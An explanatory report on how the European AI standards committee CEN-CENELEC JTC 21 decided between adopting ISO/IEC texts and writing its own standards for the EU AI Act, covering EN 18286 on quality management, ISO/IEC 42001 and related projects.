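# How CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 chose between adopting ISO/IEC standards and drafting its own

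## The committee, its mandate and the three ways to make a European standard

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for artificial intelligence. Its parent bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which does the same work for electrical engineering. Both are associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and the committee's main task has been to supply standards that companies can use to comply with that law. An international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, had already been working on AI standards since 2018. For each subject on which the law needed a standard, JTC 21 could adopt an international text, develop one with SC 42, or write its own European standard.

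### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in a machine. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for these systems on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for keeping their systems in line with the law. An amendment of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed these obligations.

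The articles contain little technical detail. Article 15 calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. This is deliberate. Since 2008, EU product law has followed the New Legislative Framework, a common set of rules under which legislation sets the objectives and technical standards offer a way to meet them. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, traces this approach to predecessors in the 1980s. In its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that applying the approach to AI was newly difficult because standards bodies had never before built detailed specifications for risks to fundamental rights on top of product safety law.

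Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that its system complies. But a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because it is then up to a public authority to disprove conformity. Without such a standard, the provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend that reading. A company that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption on human oversight. Even so, the legal certainty is valuable enough that Hallensleben calls harmonised standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance."

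### The Commission's request

JTC 21's mandate comes from a standardisation request the European Commission issued on 22 May 2023, the *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag an das Europäische Komitee für Normung* (2023). Standards bodies file it as M/593. It is an implementing decision with equally binding English, French and German texts. Its legal basis is Article 10(1) of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, which lets the Commission ask the European standards bodies for particular standards by a set date. Those bodies may refuse, but CEN and CENELEC accepted.

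The AI Act was still a bill at that point, so the Commission asked for European standards or other "standardisation deliverables" and not yet for harmonised standards. In the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the annexes to the decision, it warned CEN and CENELEC that a request for harmonised standards on the same subjects might follow. It did, in June 2025, with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). Standards catalogues treat this second decision, M/613, as an amendment to M/593, although in legal form it repeals and replaces the first. The ten subjects stayed the same, and the 2025 text ties them to articles of the finished Act:

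| Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management systems | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management systems, including monitoring after a product is on the market | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

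Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

The European Commission allowed CEN and CENELEC to use international standards on a condition that changed with each version of its request. Its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) let them adopt ISO and IEC texts if they adapted them to the requirements of EU law. The final 2023 decision dropped that wording. It noted that CEN and CENELEC can adopt certain international standards, and it called the standards under the request strategically important for the Union. It allowed cooperation with ISO and IEC provided that the results fully matched European values and particularities. The 2025 decision stated more directly that harmonised standards may rest wholly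 or partly on ISO or IEC standards, but should not do so "unless compatibility with the purpose and approach of that Regulation can be ensured", including compatibility with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations.

The Commission pushed JTC 21 towards international standards only on vocabulary. The 2023 annexes required all the deliverables to share one terminology, based as far as possible on international standards. On everything else, CEN and CENELEC only had to take international work into account where appropriate. The request therefore left JTC 21 a choice on most subjects, although the committee would have to show that any international text it adopted was suitable for a European law.

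### JTC 21 and SC 42

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs JTC 21 as of August 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the secretariat. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) lists five working groups: a strategic advisory group and groups for operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity.

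According to Hallensleben, JTC 21 had more than 140 experts by late 2024, and an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 contributed through about 24 national "mirror committees". A mirror committee is the group within a national standards body that follows the European work, and experts apply to join JTC 21 through that national body. Germany's mirror committee is run jointly by DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE. CEN-CENELEC (2025) later counted over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries. Experts draft the standards, but the national bodies vote on them. A large company can gain considerable influence over the wording by sending skilled full-time staff to the working groups, though it has no vote. Commission officials also attend as "European Counsellors", who watch for conflicts with the Act and do not help draft the standards.

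SC 42 works in a similar way on a larger scale. It is a subcommittee of the joint technical committee on information technology of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It draws more experts and national committees than JTC 21, and its members include the United States and China. Many European national bodies take part in both committees, so Europeans help write SC 42's texts but cannot decide their content alone. SC 42's other members have no particular reason to shape a text around the EU's AI Act.

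### Two agreements and three routes

The Vienna Agreement governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for IEC and CENELEC. Both apply here because SC 42 belongs jointly to ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 to CEN and CENELEC. The agreements are meant to spare the same pool of experts from writing the same standard twice. In slides on JTC 21's work, Danish Standards summarised the Vienna Agreement as a principle of "international first".

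That preference is weaker than the slogan suggests. Hallensleben writes that international standardisation does not automatically override European standardisation, though JTC 21 aims to reuse as much of SC 42's output as it can, to save time and to keep the two sets of standards close together. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) similarly commits the committee to mirroring the work of ISO and IEC "whenever meaningfully possible", but it also lists grounds for writing European texts: the EU's fundamental rights, the AI Act itself, related laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, and the legislative timetable. The plan does not rank these grounds or define how badly an international text must fit before JTC 21 should set it aside, so the committee had to judge that case by case.

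The business plan also names the three ways of producing a standard.

Adoption starts from an existing ISO/IEC text drafted by SC 42. JTC 21 submits the text to a public enquiry and a Formal Vote, and the national bodies of CEN and CENELEC decide whether to accept it. An accepted text carries the prefix EN ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, became EN ISO/IEC 22989 in 2023. This route is fast and gives companies the same text in Europe as elsewhere, but JTC 21 receives the text only after drafting has ended. It can add a European foreword or annexes, and its 2024 slides mention adapting ISO/IEC texts as well as adopting them, but a heavy rewrite would lose most of what adoption saves.

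In parallel development, the international and European levels produce one text together. The committee transfers the work to ISO under the Vienna Agreement, so SC 42 usually leads the drafting, and national bodies then vote at both levels. If both votes succeed, the same text becomes both an international and a European standard. In early 2024 JTC 21 had two such projects under way, on logging and on measuring the accuracy of systems that process human language. Europeans have more say over the wording than in adoption, because the text is still open. But every clause they want for the AI Act needs agreement from countries where the Act does not apply, and neither side can finish on its own timetable. JTC 21 can refuse this route. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps a JTC 21 task group to publish, reported that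 the committee had declined joint development on two key standards for the Act.

The third route is to draft the standard in Europe, which JTC 21 calls "home-grown" work. A JTC 21 working group appoints a project editor and writes the text, only the European national bodies vote, and the result is an EN without an ISO/IEC number. JTC 21 also produces home-grown technical reports, which inform readers but set no requirements. This route leaves the committee free to follow the Act article by article, but it is slow. The business plan put the normal time for a European standard at three to five years. Home-grown drafting was at first the fallback. The business plan reserved it for subjects that no other standards organisation was already developing. In its 2024 slides, the committee asked how to build solid harmonised standards in two years, and the first answer it listed was to adopt or adapt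 from ISO/IEC.

### From a draft to the Official Journal

A text that JTC 21 drafts itself begins as a working draft and then goes to public enquiry. The national bodies run the enquiry, each in its own country, and anyone in a member country may comment without belonging to the national body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. The working group resolves the comments, and the national bodies then hold the Formal Vote. If it succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the text as a European standard. In October 2025 they made an exception to this sequence for some late drafts.

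At this point the standard still gives no presumption of conformity. Under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must first assess whether the text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission will publish the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal only if it does, and that publication makes the standard harmonised. For example, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management systems, which JTC 21 drafted itself, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, after the Commission had published its reference. During those three months, a company could buy and follow the standard but could not rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

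An ISO/IEC text that JTC 21 adopts does not gain legal effect from adoption alone. The letters EN in front of its number mean that the national bodies approved it in a vote, in which the Commission has no part. EN ISO/IEC 22989 appeared in 2023, before the AI Act was in force, so it could not have been harmonised under the Act at that time. To gain legal effect, an adopted text would have to pass the same assessment as a European one, and the European Commission set demanding terms for that assessment in 2025. Each harmonised standard needs an annex, usually Annex ZA, that links its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the relevant requirements the standard does not cover. The standard also may not contradict the Act's definitions. SC 42 writes for a worldwide readership and has no reason to prepare this annex, so someone in Europe has to add it, and can do so honestly only where the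 clauses correspond to the articles.

JTC 21 cannot avoid this by writing a short European standard that refers to an ISO/IEC one. Under the 2025 request, a clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements which that standard addresses.

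## Which ISO/IEC standards the committee took over, and what that achieved

JTC 21's rule was to base its work on international texts wherever possible, "to minimize divergence and speed up delivery", and to write its own standard where that was necessary or more efficient. The rule appears in a note on a dashboard of its work programme dated 31 August 2024. The committee normally keeps its project tracking internal, but it released the dashboard that September, citing intense outside interest, as an annex to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). According to the newsletter, much of the committee's own drafting was meant to fill gaps between the Act's requirements and what ISO had available or nearly ready.

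Under this rule, JTC 21 could justify a European text on efficiency alone, and it did so in at least two cases. SC 42 had proposed jointly developing a technical report on data governance, but JTC 21 declined because its own draft was already too far advanced. It rejected parallel development of a report on environmentally sustainable AI for the same reason. Neither refusal was based on a conflict between an international text and the AI Act.

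The table below sorts the main items on the dashboard by route. The last column draws mainly on Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on standards.

| Route | Main items in August 2024 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 (terminology and concepts), 23894 (risk guidance), 8183 (data life cycle), 25059 (quality model), 5259 parts 1–4 (data quality), 42001 (AI management system) | All published as European standards, except that for 5259 the latest confirmed step is a positive vote in 2025 |
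| Parallel development, ISO/IEC in the lead | ISO/IEC 24970 (logging), 12792 (transparency taxonomy), 12791 (treatment of bias), 23282 (evaluating language systems) | 12791 and 12792 published by ISO/IEC; 24970 and 23282 in development |
| Home-grown | Risk management, quality management, trustworthiness, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | Quality management published as EN 18286:2026; the others in development |

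Most of the documents JTC 21 has published were adopted from ISO/IEC. In May 2025 the committee had 11 published documents, which ETUC listed by name. Eight came from ISO/IEC, and the other three were technical reports the committee had drafted itself, so after almost four years it had not published a European standard of its own. By July 2026 the total had risen to 18, with 35 projects in development. Four parts of ISO/IEC 5259, EN ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists would account for exactly that increase, though the data sheet that gives the total doesn't list the documents. If those are the seven additions, 13 of the 18 documents came from ISO/IEC.

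Most of the drafts meant to cover the ten subjects in the Commission's request, however, are JTC 21's own, and most were unfinished in July 2026. By then, JTC 21 had divided its trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229, into three parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy and robustness, which had been a separate part in late 2025, are not in the data sheet's selection of major projects.

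### Terminology: ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 was the most straightforward adoption, because terminology was the only subject on which the Commission had asked for international texts as far as possible. The standard defines the basic concepts of AI, and ISO and IEC provide it free of charge. JTC 21 adopted it in 2023 along with ISO/IEC 23053, which describes the components of machine learning systems. ETUC calls the two "parent standards" for many of SC 42's other documents. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, cites only ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference and uses that standard's terms. Because JTC 21 adopted the vocabulary first, it could adopt later SC 42 texts without translating their terms.

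Adoption also tied the European vocabulary to SC 42's revisions. SC 42 published both standards in 2022, when generative AI was still emerging, and has since prepared amendments to cover it. JTC 21 joined this work through parallel development led by ISO, rather than waiting to adopt the finished amendments. By December 2025 both amendments had passed their ballots with comments, and SC 42 was planning further ones on agentic AI.

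The AI Act's definitions take precedence over the ISO/IEC vocabulary, since a harmonised standard may not contradict the Act. "Risk" caused the most difficulty. SC 42 defines it in ISO/IEC 42001 as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, so it can only be bad. In December 2024 ETUC reported that the Commission was resolving this by writing the Act's definition into its amended request.

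JTC 21 therefore uses technical terms that come mostly from SC 42 and legal concepts that come from the Act. Adopting ISO/IEC 22989 saved the committee from writing its own AI glossary, but it still has to reconcile the two sets of terms. Its strategic advisory group runs a "Technical Coherence Forum" to agree on common definitions for all the working groups. ETUC reported in February 2025 that the group had also received a proposal for a document that would explain the Act's definitions to people used to ISO/IEC terms and map the different parties' responsibilities over a system's life cycle.

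### Risk guidance: ISO/IEC 23894

JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. The standard builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management guidelines, and adds advice specific to AI. According to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the standard guides organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, and they can customise it to their own context.

That flexibility is useful to a company, but it means that ISO/IEC 23894 can't be used to show compliance with Article 9. Standards mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A company can follow a recommendation closely, adapt it or decide that it doesn't apply, so an assessor has no fixed criterion for finding that the company has failed. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, concluded in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that documents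 containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. Article 9, by contrast, obliges a provider to identify and address risks, and to test its system in order to choose suitable measures. A provider that had followed every recommendation in ISO/IEC 23894 could show a market surveillance authority a sensible process, but the authority would still have to judge for itself whether that process met the law.

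JTC 21 could have fixed this only by turning recommendations into requirements throughout, which would have amounted to writing a new standard. The text also has a different purpose from Article 9, because ISO/IEC's work on risk mainly concerns organisations' objectives.

The committee does not seem to have expected the adopted guidance to cover the legal requirement. In its 2024 dashboard, it listed that guidance alongside a separate project of its own on risk management, and warned that some items on subjects in the Commission's request would not become harmonised standards. It was more explicit about ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which it had also adopted and which gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. JTC 21 noted that the request still called for a further item on the subject because that document is only a technical report. Both adoptions gave European companies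 a common reference but did not cover the legal requirement.

### The AI management system: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 can't be dismissed for the same reason, because it contains requirements. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. SC 42 published it in December 2023, and companies can have their management systems certified against it. JTC 21 nevertheless took longer to adopt it than the other two.

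On the August 2024 dashboard, adoption was still a preliminary project. JTC 21 had approved a proposal to activate it, with Belgium voting against. According to the status note, the committee had yet to determine whether adoption was still needed, and the project "Will not be harmonised by the EC." By then JTC 21 was drafting its own quality management standard, which became EN 18286. The committee described it as complementing and building on several ISO/IEC standards, including 42001.

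The project resumed in May 2025, when JTC 21 agreed at its Stavanger plenary to hold a ballot on adopting the standard directly. ETUC reported in September that the proposal had passed with 21 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. The public enquiry ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is dated 18 March 2026. National editions followed in Ireland, Germany and other countries.

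ETUC's reports on the plenary and the ballot do not explain the change of mind. The surrounding events suggest three possible reasons, but JTC 21 has not confirmed any of them.

The most persuasive explanation is that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 were no longer competing for the same role. In 2024, the committee was writing a quality management standard for the Act, so it was reasonable to ask why Europe also needed ISO/IEC 42001. By the time the enquiry opened, the two standards had clearly separate roles. ETUC wrote in December 2025 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover all the Act's quality management requirements and that EN 18286 was expected to serve as the harmonised standard. JTC 21 could now adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for general use without implying that it satisfied Article 17.

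National bodies had also begun adopting the standard separately. DIN's *Information technology* project page dates the start of German work to 10 February 2025, three months before the Stavanger plenary. A bilingual draft, DIN Media's *Information technology* (2025), followed that September, numbered DIN ISO/IEC 42001 without the letters EN that mark a European adoption. European adoption was attractive because it would give every member country the same text and spare each national body a separate procedure, though the German project may not have prompted the vote.

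Certification may be another motive. In 2025 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and DIN (2026) lists a draft European adoption of it too. With both standards, European certifiers would have a complete set for a service that companies can buy regardless of the AI Act.

The adoption required little drafting time because JTC 21 took over the 2023 text directly. The current European project dates from 4 September 2025, according to DIN. On 30 September the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, postponed registering new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, ETUC reported. If the project had started later, the adoption might have had to wait until the requested standards had been through their enquiries.

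EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission's Q&A, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, explains that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system the Act requires. A certificate based on the standard may still persuade customers that a company governs its AI carefully. The sales page for the Irish edition, NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), reminds buyers to check the Official Journal for a citation. This is useful because EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 and EN 18286:2026 both have "EN" and "2026" in their names, but only EN 18286:2026 has legal effect under the Act.

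### Parallel development: logging and transparency

Logging was the main test of whether parallel development could avoid the weakness of adoption. JTC 21 and SC 42 have developed the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, together, with ISO in the lead. In August 2024 the dashboard listed no separate European standard for logging.

SC 42 consulted its members on a committee draft in spring 2025. That summer, the experts working through the comments narrowed the scope slightly to common capabilities and requirements for recording events in AI systems. The joint draft, which also includes an information model (a common structure for the recorded data), then went to an enquiry that closed on 10 February 2026. The standard was still in development in July.

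Article 12 calls for something more specific. The JRC wanted a standard to ensure that logs help identify situations that may create risks, and that they contain what is needed to monitor compliance after a system goes on the market. It also wanted the standard to require a logging plan, with criteria for deciding which events to record. JTC 21 covers logging for the Act in its home-grown trustworthiness standard, and by July 2026 it had given logging a separate part, prEN 18229-1. The joint project supplied a technical base but didn't remove the need for a European text, so providers will have a global standard on how to log and a European one written for Article 12.

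The transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, followed a similar course. It is an ordered list of the kinds of information people might need about an AI system, with an explanation of what each means and whom it serves. Rania Wazir, of the Austrian company leiwand.ai, edited the text, so Europe had considerable influence on the drafting. SC 42 published it in late 2025. The JRC had thought it could be "a solid foundation" for the Act if it sufficiently covered risks to individuals and society. Even then, further standards would have to specify which information a provider must supply, in what form, and how clearly. JTC 21 is writing those requirements in prEN 18229-2.

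A project outside the Commission's request shows most clearly why European participants could not simply write the Act's requirements into a joint text. JTC 21 already had a fairly mature draft on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices, when it agreed to develop the standard with SC 42 under one European and one non-European editor. According to the dashboard, joint development needed a new project proposal "to remove European references".

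JTC 21 has continued to use this route where a close tie to the Act matters less. In 2025 it joined SC 42's work on functional safety, which concerns systems that must operate correctly to prevent accidents. According to DIN's listing, ISO/IEC 42102, on describing AI methods and capabilities, came out in June 2026 as both an international and a European draft.

### Data quality: adoption and a European draft side by side

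For data quality, JTC 21 put forward the first four parts of the ISO/IEC 5259 series for direct adoption while also drafting its own standards. By May 2025 the national bodies had voted in favour of adopting the four parts. Part 1 covers terminology, part 2 data quality measures, part 3 data quality management, and part 4 a process framework. The committee's own drafts were prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283, on bias.

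Part 3 of the series contains requirements, so a lack of them can't explain the second route. The JRC objected that existing ISO/IEC work on data served broader organisational objectives and did not cover several things a provider would need under Article 10. Under the Act, a provider's handling of data should respond to the risks it has identified for the people affected. A standard for the Act should give explicit criteria for choosing quality measures, define the evidence needed to show that the choice was suitable, and address biases in datasets and statistical properties such as representativeness.

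For example, the provider of a recruitment tool can use ISO/IEC 5259 to measure how complete its records of past applicants are and to set up a process for correcting errors. But to comply with Article 10, it also has to show that the data represent the people the tool will assess, and that it has looked for biases that could lead to discrimination. JTC 21 intends prEN 18284 to provide metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

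The adopted series was ready for European publication in mid-2025, while the committee's own dataset standard remained in development in July 2026. In December 2025 the working group was still preparing a working draft of that standard and asking for more contributions. Providers could therefore measure and manage data quality with a recognised international method well before they had a European standard written for Article 10.

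## Why risk and quality management were written in Europe

In September 2024, ETUC's newsletter reported that JTC 21 had declined to work with ISO/IEC on two of the main standards for the AI Act, on risk management and trustworthiness. It attributed the decision to "the specificities of the European context". The objection was that an international text would not fit, whereas JTC 21 had turned down SC 42 on data governance by saying that its own draft was too far advanced. JTC 21 had also approved two new projects of its own, on quality management and conformity assessment.

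On quality management, the Commission had already made its view known. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, writes that in May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not entirely match the Act's final text. Smith was the project editor of JTC 21's quality management standard. Hallensleben (2025), in *The Role of European Standardization for AI*, a set of slides for a seminar in Norway that May, described a "clear and early" no from the EU to simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. He gave three mismatches:

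- ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as uncertainty, while the Act needs risk to mean harm and its probability.
- ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while the Act applies to a product.
- ISO/IEC 42001 concentrates on good practice, while the Act needs measurable, enforceable requirements.

### How well the three mismatches hold up

The mismatch is clearest on risk, which Article 3(2) of the Act defines only in terms of harm, while SC 42's definition also covers good outcomes. The JRC found the same problem across ISO/IEC's work on AI, which takes "a very different approach in terms of risk objectives and definitions." Hallensleben traced the Act's definition to Guide 51, an ISO/IEC document on safety, so this is not really a dispute between Europe and the rest of the world. The EU had followed the product safety tradition, while SC 42 had followed ISO's tradition of general risk management.

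The contrast between organisation and product fits Article 9 better than Article 17. Article 9 requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system throughout its life. A company-wide policy on AI risk can't replace it. Article 17 is partly about the organisation. It requires the provider to allocate responsibilities among management and staff and to manage resources, but also to have procedures for designing and testing its systems. The JRC likewise wanted a product view to "complement" the organisational one.

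ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, and companies can be certified against it, so Hallensleben's point about good practice is too strong. The difficulty is that each company selects from the standard's list of controls, giving reasons for what it leaves out. According to Smith, a standard written for the Act must not leave the provider that kind of arbitrary choice. Article 17 sets out the minimum a quality management system must include, so a provider can't decide, for example, that reporting serious incidents doesn't apply to it.

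For a webinar on certification, the British standards body BSI checked ISO/IEC 42001 for six elements of Article 17 (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*). It found nothing on three of them: a compliance strategy, serious incident reporting and communication with authorities. For the other three (design and testing, data management, and monitoring after sale), it found only optional controls or organisation-level requirements.

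The European Commission gives a shorter explanation in its Q&A, mentioning only the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001. None of these sources is disinterested, since Hallensleben chairs JTC 21, the JRC belongs to the Commission, and BSI sells certification. But readers can check the mismatch on risk themselves by comparing the two definitions.

### An invented example: 200 rejected applicants

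Suppose a company sells a hiring tool, and an employer uses it to screen 10,000 applicants. The tool wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 200 people.

An assessment centred on the company starts from the company's objectives. If the contract allows an error rate of 3%, the tool meets its target. The employer still has plenty of qualified candidates and is unlikely to complain. The company records a small risk of lost business, legal claims and bad publicity, and can weigh the time saved on screening against that risk.

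Under the Act's definition, the provider has to start from the 200 people who each lost a chance at a job because of an error. It must estimate how likely and how severe that harm is, and the overall error rate is not enough for this. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are over 55, and 120 of the 200 wrongful rejections fall on them. Their error rate is 12%, compared with about 0.9% for the other 9,000. The average is still 2%, but the provider now has a possible case of age discrimination.

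| | Centred on the company | Under the Act's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost contracts, claims, bad publicity | Qualified people lose a chance at a job |
| Probability | 2%, within the contract's limit | 12% for applicants over 55, 0.9% for the rest |
| Severity | Cost to the company, less the time saved | 200 people affected, most of them unaware of the error and unlikely to get the chance back |
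| Likely response | Keep monitoring | Find the cause, correct it and test again |

The contrast would be less sharp in practice than in the example, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess the possible consequences of its AI systems for individuals and groups. A careful company could therefore discover the same 120 people. But under the standard, the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, and to test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

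The Act doesn't say what error rate would be acceptable either, so JTC 21 had to work on that question itself. In 2024 its working group on risk management set up a separate group on risk acceptability.

### What EN 18286 contains

EN 18286 specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, identifies its main users as organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. The scope in the October 2025 draft did not include this statement. A provider that already has a quality system does not need to run a second one. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft sent out for enquiry, gives the example of medical device makers, who can build the new requirements into their existing ISO 13485 system.

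The draft defines "quality" as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality also covers what customers expect. Under EN 18286, a hiring tool that discriminated against older applicants would be of poor quality even if the employer in the example were delighted with the weeks of work it saved.

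Naderi and colleagues divide the main clauses into two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 concern the organisation: compliance strategy, management responsibility, planning, staff competence, communication and reviews of how well the quality management system works. Clauses 8 and 9 follow each AI system from conception through design, testing and release to monitoring in use. They cover data management, suppliers, changes to the AI system and the reporting of serious incidents. The standard also has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 does not list.

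The compliance strategy connects the quality system to the rest of the Act. Under the draft, the provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its system, then chooses how to meet each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight. It may use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a common specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard, or a technical solution of its own. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that relies on a method it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment. Because most of the other standards for the Act are unfinished, this flexibility lets a provider apply EN 18286 now and fill the gaps by other means.

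A separate annex describes procedures for consulting interested parties on fundamental rights and ways to estimate the impact on affected people. It is informative in the draft, meaning it sets no requirements. A note in the definitions lists consultation among the ways to check whether measures against a risk to fundamental rights are working. The provider might consult the people affected or a civil society organisation that can speak for them. For example, the provider of the hiring tool could ask an organisation of older workers to review its results, but neither the annex nor the note requires this.

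Two further annexes map the clauses to ISO 9001:2015 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the sales page for the British edition, recommends the mapping to companies that already have a system based on ISO/IEC 42001. Another annex explains how EN 18286 relates to the other harmonised standards, and Annex ZA links its clauses to the Act.

### From enquiry to citation

The enquiry on prEN 18286 ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National bodies could vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, among them ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. By Smith's account, the draft reached this stage before the logging standard that JTC 21 was developing jointly with SC 42, so drafting in Europe was not the slower route in this case.

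The formal approval vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and announced its publication on 30 July. Their announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), called it the first harmonised European standard for the Act, although the Commission had not yet cited it. The Commission later cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October.

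JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to cover Article 17, so a sound quality system does not create a presumption that the hiring tool itself meets Articles 9 to 15. To know the exact coverage, a provider needs to read both Annex ZA and the Commission's decision, which may set further limits.

### The risk management standard, prEN 18228

JTC 21's own standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, replaced an earlier project for a checklist of AI risks. It was still a working draft in October 2025. It has since become a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228* (2026), which carries a warning that it may change without notice.

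The draft of EN 18286 nevertheless took its definitions of risk, harm, severity and affected person from prEN 18228. Under the shared definition, the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on the nature and strength of the harm, how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether those at risk are under 18 or disproportionately exposed. To assess these factors, the provider of the hiring tool would have to look into who the 200 people are. Because JTC 21 finished the quality standard first, any later change to these definitions could make the two standards inconsistent.

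### The costs of separate European texts

The institutions that supported writing standards in Europe also made some of the arguments against it. JTC 21's rule was to prefer international texts because they reduced divergence and saved time. The JRC warned in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take significant time, and pointed out that Europe could draw on ISO and IEC work instead.

Duplicate audits are the most concrete worry for companies. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 as high in all six areas of general management they compared, including leadership, planning and document control. A company audited against both standards would present much of the same evidence twice unless the auditor combined the two audits. The BSI team answers that a company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system already has most of the management structure, and that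 EN 18286 adds evidence about each AI system. This is plausible, but it is BSI's own assessment and includes no figures on audit time or cost.

The worry about duplicate audits also applies to fewer companies than it might seem. As Smith explains, the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems check their own quality management, so the provider of the hiring tool could do this without paying an outside auditor. BSI wrongly tells customers in its slides that any provider of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. Duplicate audits are more likely for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, where an outside body already has to assess the product.

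A company that sells worldwide also has to work with two standards. EN 18286 will become a national standard in some countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, because CEN's members in 34 countries must adopt European standards. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC 42001 is more likely to be the common reference.

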